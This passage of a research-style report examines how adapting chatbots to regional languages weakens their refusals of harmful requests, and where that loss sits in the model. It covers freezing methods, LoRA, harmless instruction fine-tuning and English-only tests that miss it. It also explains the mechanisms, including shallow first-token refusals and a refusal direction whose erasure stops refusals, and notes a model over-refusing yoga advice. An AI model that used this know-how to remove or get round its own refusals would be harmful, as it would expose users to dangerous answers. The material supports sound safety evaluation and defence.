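With SSU, the English safety score was 0.850 for the smaller model and 0.805 for the larger one, compared with 0.797 and 0.737 under full fine-tuning. Their IFEval scores were 0.669 and 0.730, respectively. Performance in the new languages was close to that of full fine-tuning. Translation was slightly better at both sizes, while reading comprehension was slightly higher for the smaller model, at 0.403, and slightly lower for the larger one, at 0.486.

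Freezing half the columns at random also helped, but less, with safety scores of 0.835 and 0.783. So the choice of columns matters, and English conversation data seems to be a good guide to which ones to freeze. When Yamaguchi and colleagues replaced the model's own instruction data with Alpaca, a public set of general instructions, the smaller model still scored 0.849 for safety after training on Igbo.

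Their explanation for freezing whole columns is less convincing. They write that freezing a column leaves one output of the matrix unchanged, but by their own definition a column belongs to one input, and every output also depends on columns that are still training. The experiment does support the choice, though. In Igbo, freezing columns kept IFEval at 0.670, compared with 0.548 for freezing the same share of rows and 0.457 for freezing scattered individual weights.

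SSU also reduced language mixing. A copy trained with a rival method answered an English question about how to look after a wooden table in a mix of English and Igbo. Two such methods produced mixed-language answers to 6.4% and 16.9% of English prompts, compared with 1.0% for SSU. Some of the apparent loss of ability in these tests may therefore come from answering in the wrong language.

The developer can choose how much of the model to freeze. Yamaguchi and colleagues tried shares from zero to 87.5% on the smaller model, with Igbo as the new language. As they froze more, chat and safety scores in English generally rose and performance in Igbo generally fell, with a sharp drop on knowledge questions beyond 37.5%. They suggest freezing half by default, at least 60% if existing abilities matter most, and under 40% if the new language matters most. A ministry would probably want the new language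 to work well, so it would lean towards the settings that protect refusals least.

Safety fell less in a newer model, Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning in Igbo lowered its safety score from 0.786 to 0.778, and SSU ended at 0.781, but the difference between the methods is too small to mean much. The test covered only Igbo, and full fine-tuning still lowered the mathematics score from 0.853 to 0.666.

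### LoRA forgets less, and often learns less

LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, so it looks like a way to protect a chatbot's abilities and refusals without much computation. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested AdaLoRA, a variant that divides its limited rank unevenly among the weight matrices. It kept the smaller model at 0.824 on English safety and 0.669 on IFEval, and the larger model at 0.799 and 0.719.

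But the models hardly learned the new languages. Translation scores into them went from 20.1 to 19.9 at the smaller size and from 22.4 to 23.0 at the larger, and reading comprehension fell slightly at both sizes. The protection was also inconsistent. After training on Hausa and Igbo, the smaller copies scored 0.806 and 0.805 for safety, no better than the 0.807 and 0.816 of full fine-tuning. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result from 2025, in which using LoRA to teach a model a low-resource language weakened its refusals even though the data contained nothing harmful.

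Other work finds the same pattern for abilities. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarises a 2024 comparison on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, in which LoRA at ranks 16 and 64 learned less than full fine-tuning. Raising the rank to 256 closed the gap for instruction tuning but not for continued pretraining. Learning a new language probably requires a more complicated change to the model's weights than learning a new style of answer.

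The settings partly explain this result, though. AdaLoRA had a target rank of only 8 in the five-language experiment, whereas the Traditional Chinese project described earlier used 512 for its continued pretraining. AdaLoRA also used the same learning rate (which sets the size of each update) as full fine-tuning. LoRA is more sensitive to that setting, and Yamaguchi and colleagues say they lacked the resources to tune every method. A better-tuned LoRA might have learned more Igbo and perhaps forgotten more English.

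*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning also learns less and forgets less when the learning rate is lower. In its experiments, with the same optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight updates) as in pretraining, some version of full fine-tuning always learned more and forgot less than LoRA. Those experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so the results may not carry over to training on raw text in a new language.

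*Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six methods that train only a few parameters and found that LoRA forgot least in 9 of 12 settings. In one of the other three, hyperparameter tuning had picked an unusually high learning rate for LoRA, and LoRA forgot the most. A region whose contractor says it "only used LoRA" should therefore ask for the rank, the learning rate and a test of the model's refusals.

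### The damage can begin within a few steps

Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, tracked forgetting while training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Basque. They trained one version on Basque text alone and another on Basque mixed with English, which made up a fifth of the text. At intervals they tested whether the model could infer a rule from examples, such as picking the largest of three numbers. The test contains no words, so a model doesn't need Basque or English to pass it.

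The model scored 44.7% before training, 43.4% after training on a mixture that included English, and 20.1% after training on Basque alone. Most of the damage came at the start of the Basque-only run, when the score fell to nearly zero within a few steps and then slowly recovered. The weights moved further in the first ten steps of that run than in the entire run with English.

Both runs became about equally good at predicting Basque text, so a developer watching only that usual measure would have missed this. On Basque exam questions, the run with English scored 34.1%, against 28.9% for the run without it. Including English in only the first tenth of training worked about as well as keeping it throughout.

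Including English in the training mixture helped less with the other two languages. Scores on the pattern test still fell to 32.6% for Arabic and 30.8% for Indonesian, compared with 23.8% and 27.3% without English. Llama 3.1, a newer model, barely lost any accuracy on this test when trained on Basque, with or without English.

These were pretrained models with no trained refusals to lose. Results from the five-language study hint that refusals may also weaken early in training. Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated their full fine-tuning in Igbo with 20 million tokens instead of 200 million. The shorter run caused only a tenth of the longer run's loss on IFEval, but nearly half of its loss in safety. The safety score fell from 0.851 to 0.835 in the shorter run and to 0.816 in the longer one. The shorter run also produced more than half of the longer run's improvement in translation. The safety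 differences are small and come from one run each, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that a short training run is harmless.

Mixing in some of the original training text, known as replay, helps in longer runs too. *EvoLM* (2025) continued the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter model on up to 50 billion tokens of specialist text. The model's earlier abilities declined gradually as the amount of specialist text grew, but replaying 8 billion tokens of the original data kept them higher at every amount. Pretraining text contains few refusals, however, so replaying it may do little to preserve them, and mixing in conversation data seems more likely to help.

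### Where the forgetting sits

Part of the explanation may lie in the arithmetic of next-token prediction. The model gives each token $k$ a score $z_k$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p_k$. The gradient, which tells the training program how to change each score, is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k$$

where $y_k$ is 1 if token $k$ really came next and 0 if it didn't. For a token that never appears in the new text, $y_k$ is always 0. The gradient is then always positive, and every step pushes the token's score down. Many English words are in this position during training on Korean, and so, presumably, are the markers that structure a conversation.

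Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, froze different parts of models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and traced the forgetting mainly to the output weights of rarely seen tokens. In models with up to 12 billion parameters, a one-line change to the optimiser prevented 39% to 68% of the forgetting without hurting what the models learned. Editing the same weights after training instead reversed less than 5% of it.

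Ahuja and Blevins (2026), in *Specializing Without Forgetting*, point to a different part of the model. They adapted the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to five language families, then moved some layers back towards their original weights. Doing this to the middle layers recovered the most reading comprehension, while the effect on translation varied with the language family and the direction. Adaptation probably damages different abilities in different parts of the model. Both papers are about abilities, so a fix that restores English vocabulary or reading comprehension may not restore refusals.

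### Refusals in the new language

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested safety only in English. A copy adapted to Igbo could therefore keep its score of 0.85 and still answer harmful requests written in Igbo. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) documents that instruction-tuned models already fail to refuse some harmful requests in low-resource languages. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that how harmless instruction data affects safety depends on the language of the test.

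The five-language study included one test of instruction-following in the new languages. The researchers gave translation requests in the local language and checked whether the answer was in the right language, had the right number of sentences and ended with the right punctuation. Under full fine-tuning, the smaller model's pass rate fell from 77% to 2% for translation into Hausa and from 80% to 40% for Igbo. SSU kept Hausa at 63% and raised Igbo to 91%. Training on raw text can therefore damage a chatbot's ability to follow instructions even in the language it is meant to improve, but this test did not measure whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

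Sainz and colleagues tested refusals directly. They trained Llama 3.1 chatbots with 8 and 70 billion parameters on a mixture of Basque text and a million English instructions, which the starting models had generated. They added no preference training and expected the refusals to carry over. The training raised the average score on Basque tests from 51% to 62% for the smaller model and from 68% to 78% for the larger. Three people then labelled the models' answers to harmful requests in Basque and English.

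| Model | Harmful requests answered, Basque | Harmful requests answered, English |
|---|---|---|
| 8B chatbot, before adaptation | 8% | 4% |
| 8B chatbot, adapted | 24% | 16% |
| 8B pretrained model, given the same training | 44% | 20% |
| 70B chatbot, before adaptation | 20% | 8% |
| 70B chatbot, adapted | 4% | 4% |

The test had only 50 prompts, some of them harmless ones to check for over-refusal. Every rate is a multiple of 4%, which suggests 25 harmful prompts. If so, the smaller chatbot went from answering two of them in Basque to six, and the larger one from five to one. Either change could easily be due to chance.

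The smaller chatbot's low starting figure is also misleading. Sainz and colleagues attribute it to poor comprehension, since the model often gave incoherent but safe replies in Basque. A model taught a new language can therefore comply more often simply because it now understands the requests. Better comprehension can't explain the rise in English from 4% to 16%. That rise looks more like forgetting, although it amounts to about three extra prompts. The pretrained model answered more harmful requests than the others, so starting from a finished chatbot probably carried some refusals over into Basque.

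A larger model isn't necessarily safer to adapt. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found that larger models forget slightly less after continued pretraining on specialist text, but in the five-language study the larger model lost more of its safety score than the smaller one. Neuwinger and colleagues also report that increasing size alone doesn't remove the trade-off between refusing harmful requests in many languages and answering harmless ones. The Basque project mixed conversations into its raw text and the five-language study did not, so the good result at 70 billion parameters may be due as much to those million English instructions as to the model's size.

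## What does fine-tuning on harmless local instructions do to refusals?

Fine-tuning a chatbot on local instructions about recipes, letters and history homework often makes it answer more harmful requests, even though the examples contain nothing about burglary or bombs. The increase can be much larger in the local language than in English. It occurs even though instruction fine-tuning looks gentler than training on raw text, since the examples keep the conversational format in which the model learned to refuse, and a developer may need only a thousand of them.

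Fine-tuning on harmless English instructions is already known to weaken refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two chatbots for a single pass on ordinary instruction sets, tested them on 330 harmful requests, and counted the answers that a GPT-4 judge gave the worst score for harm. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of these answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after training on Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% after training on Dolly, a similar set. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, it rose from 0.3% to 16.1% with Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% with Dolly. Both models are long out of date, so these figures establish that the problem exists but are a poor guide to its size today.

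### The same thousand examples in nine languages

In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Will Hawkins and colleagues tested whether the language of the training data matters by changing the language while keeping the content the same. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 English prompts and answers, using Dolly as a starting point, and checked by hand that none touched on safety. The same model then translated the set into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog.

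The team used LoRA to train six small chatbots on each version: Gemma-3 (1 and 4 billion parameters), Llama-3.2 (1 and 3 billion) and Qwen3 (0.6 and 4 billion). They trained each combination with three random seeds, which set the chance elements of training. They did this for one pass through the data and separately for three, producing 324 fine-tuned models. The six starting models and 27 extra runs at a gentler setting bring the total to 357. The main results come from the models trained for one pass.

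Each model then received 440 harmful requests in English and the same requests in the language of its training data. Native speakers had checked all 440 machine translations in their language and rewritten any that changed the meaning.

### What the test counts as an answer

The requests come from *SORRY-Bench*, which Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) built because earlier test sets had many requests about fraud and few about self-harm. It has ten requests for each of 44 topics, which fall into four groups: hate speech, help with crimes, other inappropriate content such as political persuasion, and advice that should come from a professional.

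A response counts as compliance if it gives substantial content that directly helps with the request, even if it adds a warning or begins with an apology. Everything else counts as a refusal, including nonsense and a "Sure" with nothing useful after it. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, fine-tuned on 2,640 human judgements, classifies the responses. Its agreement with people is 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

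A compliance rate well above zero can be normal on this test, which includes requests that most chatbots will answer, such as those for legal advice. Xie and colleagues measured overall rates of 30% for GPT-4o and 35% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

Counting nonsense as refusal strongly affects the results outside English. An older Mistral chatbot complied with 67% of the requests in English but only 9% when they were translated into Malayalam, because it could barely handle the language. Gemma 7B's compliance rate rose from 18% in English to 78% in Marathi. GPT-4o stayed within about four percentage points of its English rate in all five languages tested. As with the smaller Basque chatbot, a low compliance rate in a regional language may only mean that the model can't write a usable answer.

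### The language of the test can reverse the result

The 4-billion-parameter Gemma shows why the choice of test language matters. Training on the English examples barely changed its compliance rate in English. After training on the Portuguese examples, it answered four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as the starting model had. The starting model must have refused at least three quarters of them, since a rate above 25% can't quadruple. Training in languages other than English generally lowered the model's compliance rate in English, so someone who tested only in English would usually have concluded that the adaptation had made it safer.

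The other models behaved differently. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma complied much more often in both tests after training in any language except Irish. Both Llama models complied more often in English whatever language they were trained in, but their results in the training language were mixed. The 3-billion-parameter Llama complied more often in the training language only when that language was English, Hindi, Portuguese or Spanish. The smallest Qwen complied less often in both tests after training in any language except Chinese.

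Hawkins and colleagues give exact rates for three of the models in three languages. The table includes two strengths of training, which differ in $\alpha/r$, the factor by which LoRA scales its correction. This factor was 8 in the main experiments and 2 in the weaker runs.

| Model | Trained in | English test: before | English test: gentle | English test: strong | Local test: before | Local test: gentle | Local test: strong |
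|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | English | 30.2% | 44.1% | 65.5% | – | – | – |
| Gemma-3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2% | 36.8% | 72.0% | 17.7% | 42.5% | 60.3% |
| Gemma-3 1B | Hindi | 30.2% | 44.8% | 76.8% | 16.6% | 43.3% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | English | 34.5% | 35.0% | 38.4% | – | – | – |
| Llama-3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5% | 42.1% | 49.5% | 13.2% | 25.9% | 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5% | 43.0% | 50.5% | 23.0% | 25.3% | 13.7% |
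| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2% | 66.8% | 69.8% | – | – | – |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% | 68.6% | 72.5% | 65.7% | 47.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% | 46.0% | 36.5% | 42.3% | 12.6% | 4.8% |

In the Llama rows, training on the English examples changed the model's English compliance rate by 0.5 or 3.9 points. Training on translations of the same examples changed it by 7.6 to 16 points, even though the translated data contained no English. Published English experiments may therefore understate the effect of fine-tuning in another language.

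### A Portuguese chatbot that looks fine in English

Suppose a school authority in Brazil fine-tunes the 1-billion-parameter Gemma on the thousand Portuguese examples at the gentle setting, and a contractor then tests its refusals in English. The adapted model answers about 162 of the 440 harmful requests, up from about 133 before fine-tuning, which is worse but not alarming.

The contractor might even find some reassurance here. A version trained on the English examples at the same setting answers about 194, so the Portuguese version looks safer. The 6.6-point rise could also be luck, because it comes from a single training run and results vary between runs. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeated one fine-tuning job on a small Llama model with different seeds and got compliance rates from 73% to 82% on this same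 test.

In Portuguese, which the pupils will be writing in, the starting model answered about 78 of the requests and the adapted model answered about 187. This rise of almost 25 percentage points is nearly four times the rise in English and far too large to be explained by the random seed.

Part of this rise may come from the model getting better at Portuguese, a possibility that Hawkins and colleagues raise for local languages in general. A thousand examples can't teach a model much Portuguese, but they could teach it to use what it already knows. The explanation hardly matters to the authority, since the pupils get more than twice as many harmful answers regardless.

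### Gentler training can make the English check worse

The main runs had a high effective learning rate of about $4 \times 10^{-4}$ (a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ multiplied by the scaling factor of 8), so the obvious objection is that the team trained the models too hard. Hawkins and colleagues chose this rate deliberately, so that the models would change noticeably after so few examples. The gentle runs had a scaling factor of 2 and an effective rate of about $10^{-4}$. The Traditional Chinese project described earlier used the same scaling factor, so regional developers do use this setting.

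For Gemma, the gentle setting protected English far better than it protected the local language. In the Portuguese version, moving from the strong setting to the gentle one shrank the rise in English compliance from 41.8 points to 6.6, but shrank the rise in Portuguese only from 42.6 to 24.8. In the Hindi version, the rise in English shrank from 46.6 points to 14.6, while the rise in Hindi didn't shrink (25.4 points at the strong setting, 26.7 at the gentle one). An English test would have caught the problem in both versions at the strong setting. A developer who lowers the learning rate to protect the model could therefore end up with damage that is smaller but harder to detect with an English test. These results cover only one model in two languages, and nobody seems to have checked whether they hold more widely.

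The paper's claim that all the gently trained models drifted significantly is slightly too strong. The Llama trained in English moved by half a point, and the one trained in Hindi moved by 2.3 points in Hindi, which could easily be noise.

Three passes through the data usually gave about the same English compliance rates as one, so most of the change had happened by the end of the first pass. With five passes, compliance often fell to zero, apparently because the models had stopped working.

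### Fewer harmful answers can mean a broken model

The smallest Qwen complied with 42.3% of the harmful Hindi requests before training in Hindi and 4.8% afterwards, at the strong setting. This drop may not mean the model became safer, because it also began to fail at harmless English requests after fine-tuning, which Hawkins and colleagues read as a sign that it was collapsing. It already refused few harmful English requests, answering 83.2% of them before fine-tuning.

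Collapse doesn't explain most of the other results. Gemma 1B answered harmless requests about as often as before, while its compliance with harmful ones rose sharply. The team also gave every model a short version of the MMLU knowledge test. If changes in refusals were a side effect of changes in general ability, compliance should have moved consistently with these scores. Compliance rose along with the scores in Gemma 1B and, more weakly, in the larger Llama, but in the smaller Llama it rose while the scores fell. In the other three models, compliance generally fell while the scores held steady or improved.

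A ministry that tests only its new chatbot's factual accuracy will therefore learn almost nothing about whether the chatbot still refuses harmful requests. The ministry needs to test harmful and harmless requests together, in the language its citizens will use.

The amount of text available in a language was also a poor guide. In the two 1-billion-parameter models, compliance in the local test rose more for languages that are common online, with rank correlations of 0.70 for Gemma and 0.84 for Llama. In the other four models the correlation wasn't statistically significant, though with only nine languages, only a strong correlation would have been. If anything, the pattern is the reverse of the usual worry about rare languages. One possible reason is that 1-billion-parameter models are too small to write a useful harmful answer in Irish or Tagalog.

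### Weak points in the measurement

Hawkins and colleagues report that, in two-thirds of cases, compliance in the training language rose by more than it did in the standard English comparison, where both training and testing are in English. They measure the rise as a ratio, which makes it look larger when the starting rate is low. For Gemma 1B at the strong setting, training and testing in Hindi multiplied the compliance rate by 2.5, against 2.2 for English, so Hindi counts as the larger rise. In percentage points, however, Hindi rose by 25.4 and English by 35.3. Portuguese rose by more than English on both measures (3.4 times, or 42.6 points), but that may not be true of every case in the two-thirds.

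Translation is another source of error. The judge works in English, so the team used a model to translate each local answer back into English before marking it. People checked 100 of these translations per language. Accuracy was 99% for Hindi, 94% for Portuguese and at least 91% for Chinese, Danish, Greek and Spanish, but only 74% for Irish and Tagalog. In a checked sample of the training data, 17% of the Irish examples were also wrong, compared with at most 2% for any other language. The Irish results probably reflect bad translation more than anything about the language itself.

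Translation errors in Portuguese and Hindi are too rare to produce changes of 25 points, and even in clumsy English it is usually obvious whether an answer explains how to build a bomb. The automatic judge is a more serious concern, because its ratings might depend on the style of a fine-tuned model's answers as well as their content. *Lost in Refusal* (Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham, 2026) used a different judge in a separate experiment and found that harmless fine-tuning raised the share of flagged Korean answers from 5.2% to 17.9%, with no detected change in English. Human readers found a smaller rise in Korean.

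The study's biggest limitation is that its models are small. A national chatbot would probably have more than 4 billion parameters, and these models may have had unusually limited safety training.

### Larger models lose refusals too

The most extensive test on bigger models is in English. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune eight chatbots with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They trained each one on 1,600 examples from five harmless datasets, with three seeds per dataset, then tested every version on 288 harmful requests. They counted refusal as weakened if compliance rose by at least 10 points.

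| Starting model | Compliance before | Versions with weakened refusal | Compliance in those versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 34.0–59.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.1% | 9 of 15 | 23.3–33.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 24.3% | 9 of 15 | 46.2–91.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 7.3% | 4 of 15 | 18.1–23.6% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 1.0% | 10 of 15 | 11.8–47.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.4% | 7 of 15 | 13.2–35.8% |
| Qwen3 30B (uses about 3B per token) | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 11.1–21.9% |
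| Qwen3 32B | 2.1% | 9 of 15 | 13.2–21.9% |

Fine-tuning weakened refusals less in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen than in the 8-billion-parameter one, so size may help a little. But the larger model had answered one harmful request in fifty before fine-tuning, and more than half of its fine-tuned versions answered at least one in eight. Training all the weights weakened refusals more than LoRA did. After full fine-tuning on the instruction sets, the 8-billion-parameter Llama answered between 53.5% and 84.4% of harmful requests.

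The effect depended heavily on the kind of data. Among the seven models that use all their parameters for every token, Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA versions, Dolly in 18 of 21 and a set of coding instructions in 15 of 21. School mathematics problems and medical exam questions had little effect on refusals, except in OLMo, which lost 23 to 35 points after training on the mathematics problems. If this carries over to other languages, a tutor trained on Estonian exam questions would be safer than a general assistant trained on everyday Estonian requests. Most regional instruction sets are general, because they are meant to make the model a good all-round assistant in the language. The next section discusses why the two kinds of data have different effects inside the model.

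The results for Qwen seem to contradict the earlier ones. In a small extra test, Hawkins and colleagues found that compliance fell in 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models trained at the gentle setting in English and Hindi. Cao and colleagues found that it rose sharply in Qwen models of the same sizes. But SORRY-Bench includes many borderline topics on which the Qwen models were already compliant, while the 288 requests come from two sets of more plainly harmful ones. A model could become less willing to give legal advice and, at the same time, more willing to help with burglary.

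The training answers also differ. Gemini wrote one set, while the others are older public collections. Some evidence suggests that the source of the answers matters. Fine-tuning did much less harm when Fraser and colleagues replaced the answers in Alpaca and Dolly with ones written by the model being trained. But nobody has run the Qwen comparison with everything else held equal, so the disagreement is unresolved.

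In the same extra test, the 8-billion-parameter Llama complied more often in English after fine-tuning, and the increase was larger with English training data than with Hindi. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, Hindi data caused the larger increase in English. A result from one size of model may not hold for the next size up, even in the same family.

### Fine-tuning on a company's own service

A government that wants its own version of a frontier model usually has to send its training examples to the developer, which trains and runs the model. The evidence from this setting is limited but more encouraging.

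Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models and, through OpenAI's service, GPT-4o-mini on the same Alpaca and Dolly data. Compliance rose in both open models but fell in GPT-4o-mini. The paper calls the open models instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the pretrained versions, so they may have had little refusal training to lose. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini once cost $17.42 on Alpaca and $37.95 on Dolly.

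Something in OpenAI's process evidently offset the usual damage to refusals, though an outsider can't tell what. The company might mix refusals into the training data or filter the answers afterwards. The service's log showed a check against OpenAI's usage policies before the new model became available. OpenAI was also monitoring the account. Partway through the experiment, it warned the team that it had flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of ten test requests about promoting political beliefs.

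The protection was incomplete, and results varied a lot between training runs. A fine-tuned model could comply with fewer requests for hate speech but sometimes give nastier answers when it did comply. The version trained on Dolly produced a death threat about voting and a crude sexual insult, while the starting model had produced nothing similar.

According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, the company tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, such as self-harm, hate and illicit advice, and blocks it if too many answers fail in any category. Microsoft describes a similar check, which stops customers from deploying a model that produces too much violent, sexual, hateful or self-harm content. OpenAI's guide doesn't mention which languages the tests are in. If they are only in English, they could miss problems like those in the Portuguese version of Gemma. The guide also advises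 customers to run their own evaluations, which for a regional customer should mean evaluations in the regional language.

OpenAI is closing this route to most customers anyway. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never used the fine-tuning service have been unable to start since 7 May 2026, and existing customers can't create new jobs after 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model. A ministry that starts now will need another company's service, an open model, or a direct agreement like the one between OpenAI and G42.

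No public test appears to compare refusals before and after a regional adaptation made on any company's service. The GPT-4o-mini experiment used English data and requests, and the model was small and cheap even by 2025 standards. OpenAI may well have tested its Emirati and Estonian versions in Arabic and Estonian, but it hasn't published any results. The closest public evidence on a large regional model is the small test of the 70-billion-parameter Basque chatbot.

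## Why can harmless training data weaken refusals?

Whether a model refuses seems to depend on a small step just before it begins its answer, and training on ordinary instructions changes how answers begin. Researchers have studied this step through the first words of the answer, a direction in the model's internal activity, and the link between recognising a harmful request and declining it. Their accounts are mostly consistent, but none yet explains why some harmless data weakens refusals far more than other data, or why the effect differs so much between languages.

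### The first few words of an answer

Safety-trained chatbots tend to refuse in stock phrases. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful requests, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They argue that refusal training mainly changes the probabilities of these first few tokens and has little effect on the rest of the answer.

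The researchers' best evidence comes from the pretrained version of the same model, which gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When they made every answer begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. People who write those words rarely go on to do what was asked, so a pretrained model already tends to complete the refusal, and post-training only has to supply the opening.

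A little arithmetic shows why this makes refusals fragile. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest:

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Suppose refusal training cuts the first factor from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9. The probability of a harmful answer falls from 45% to 0.09%. If later training raises the first factor to 0.3, that probability rises to 27%, even though the model's tendency to continue a harmful answer, the second factor, hasn't changed.

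Ordinary post-training gives a model little reason to learn to stop partway through a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse halfway through, and a model that always opens with a refusal gets no practice at stopping later. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that the training signal is strongest at the early tokens and weakens later in the answer.

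Qi and colleagues then trained the Llama chatbot on two harmless tasks, summarising conversations and turning questions into database queries. After ten training steps, its rate of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 22.1% with the summaries and 13.6% with the queries. After more than 600 steps the rates were 25.5% and 14.9%, so most of the increase came in the first ten steps. The researchers suggest that the chatbot was likely to open a helpful answer with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the new examples began with the answer itself. Its predictions for the first tokens were therefore badly wrong, and the large corrections made in training may have disturbed the openings of refusals too.

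To test this, they added a penalty that held the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values. They also used a warm-up that kept the first ten training steps small. The table gives the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, including after an attack with harmful examples.

| Training of Llama-2-7B-Chat | Conversation summaries | Database queries | Harmful examples |
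|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 23.4% | 15.4% | 88.9% |
| With warm-up only | 3.8% | 3.3% | 89.4% |
| With penalty only | 23.1% | 2.0% | 29.1% |
| With both | 3.2% | 3.2% | 4.6% |

Protecting the first tokens clearly helps against an attack. For harmless data, however, the warm-up alone prevented most of the damage, and on conversation summaries the penalty alone prevented almost none. The penalty has no effect until the probabilities have started to move, so a few large early steps can do the damage before it takes effect. These results support the idea that large early updates cause the damage, but they are weaker evidence that the position of the tokens matters.

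The account also doesn't easily explain why refusals sometimes survived. Gemma 7B's refusal training was just as shallow by the researchers' measure, yet harmless fine-tuning raised its rate from 1.8% to at most 2.9%. They trained it at a quarter of Llama's learning rate, which may partly explain the small increase. Fine-tuning on school mathematics raised Llama's rate only to 3.3%, although solutions to mathematics problems don't open with a greeting either. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the evidence for shallow alignment comes from selected models and settings and doesn't show that post-training affects only style.

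### A direction in the model's activity

As a model reads a request, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, usually thousands of them, called an activation. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each of 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged the activations for each group, at the template tokens between the request and the answer, and subtracted one average from the other:

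$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

The result, $r$, is the refusal direction. Imagine a model whose activations have only two numbers. Two harmful requests produce $(5, 4)$ and $(7, 6)$, and two harmless ones produce $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 2)$. The averages are $(6, 5)$ and $(2, 2)$, so $r = (4, 3)$. Dividing $r$ by its length, 5, gives $(0.8, 0.6)$. An activation's score, which is its position along this direction, is 0.8 times its first number plus 0.6 times its second. The average harmful request scores 7.8 and the average harmless one 2.8, so the midpoint is 5.3. If fine-tuning moves a harmful request's activation from $(6, 5)$ to $(3, 3)$, its score falls to 4.2, which on this measure is closer to the harmless average than to the harmful one.

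The direction controls refusal. When Arditi and colleagues erased it from the activations, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, a Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The idea that a single direction controls refusal is probably a simplification. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, summarises work from 2025 that found families of directions able to control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) makes a similar case by calculating separate directions for different categories of request.

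Ordinary fine-tuning does move the refusal direction. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models for ten passes on a mixture of logic problems and everyday dialogue. They recalculated the direction along the way and compared it with the original using the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{r_{\text{old}} \cdot r_{\text{new}}}{\lVert r_{\text{old}} \rVert \, \lVert r_{\text{new}} \rVert}$$

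A value of 1 means the direction hasn't changed, and 0 means it has turned 90 degrees. In the two-number example, a change from $(4, 3)$ to $(0, 5)$ gives 0.6. The direction drifted in all three models, most sharply during the first pass, which matches the early damage that Qi and colleagues saw.

Du and colleagues also added a training penalty for moving activations along the original refusal direction. This reduced both the drift and the loss of refusals, so the drift is probably one cause of the loss. But a strong penalty made the models worse at the tasks they were learning, and some of the protection may have come from limiting how much the models changed overall. The experiment doesn't explain why everyday dialogue moves the refusal direction.

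### Recognising harm without refusing it

A fine-tuned chatbot that explains how to rob a bank might no longer distinguish that request from a harmless one, or it might distinguish them as well as before and answer anyway. A compliance rate doesn't show which is happening, so Cao and colleagues examined the internals of the 138 fine-tuned models whose refusals the previous section described.

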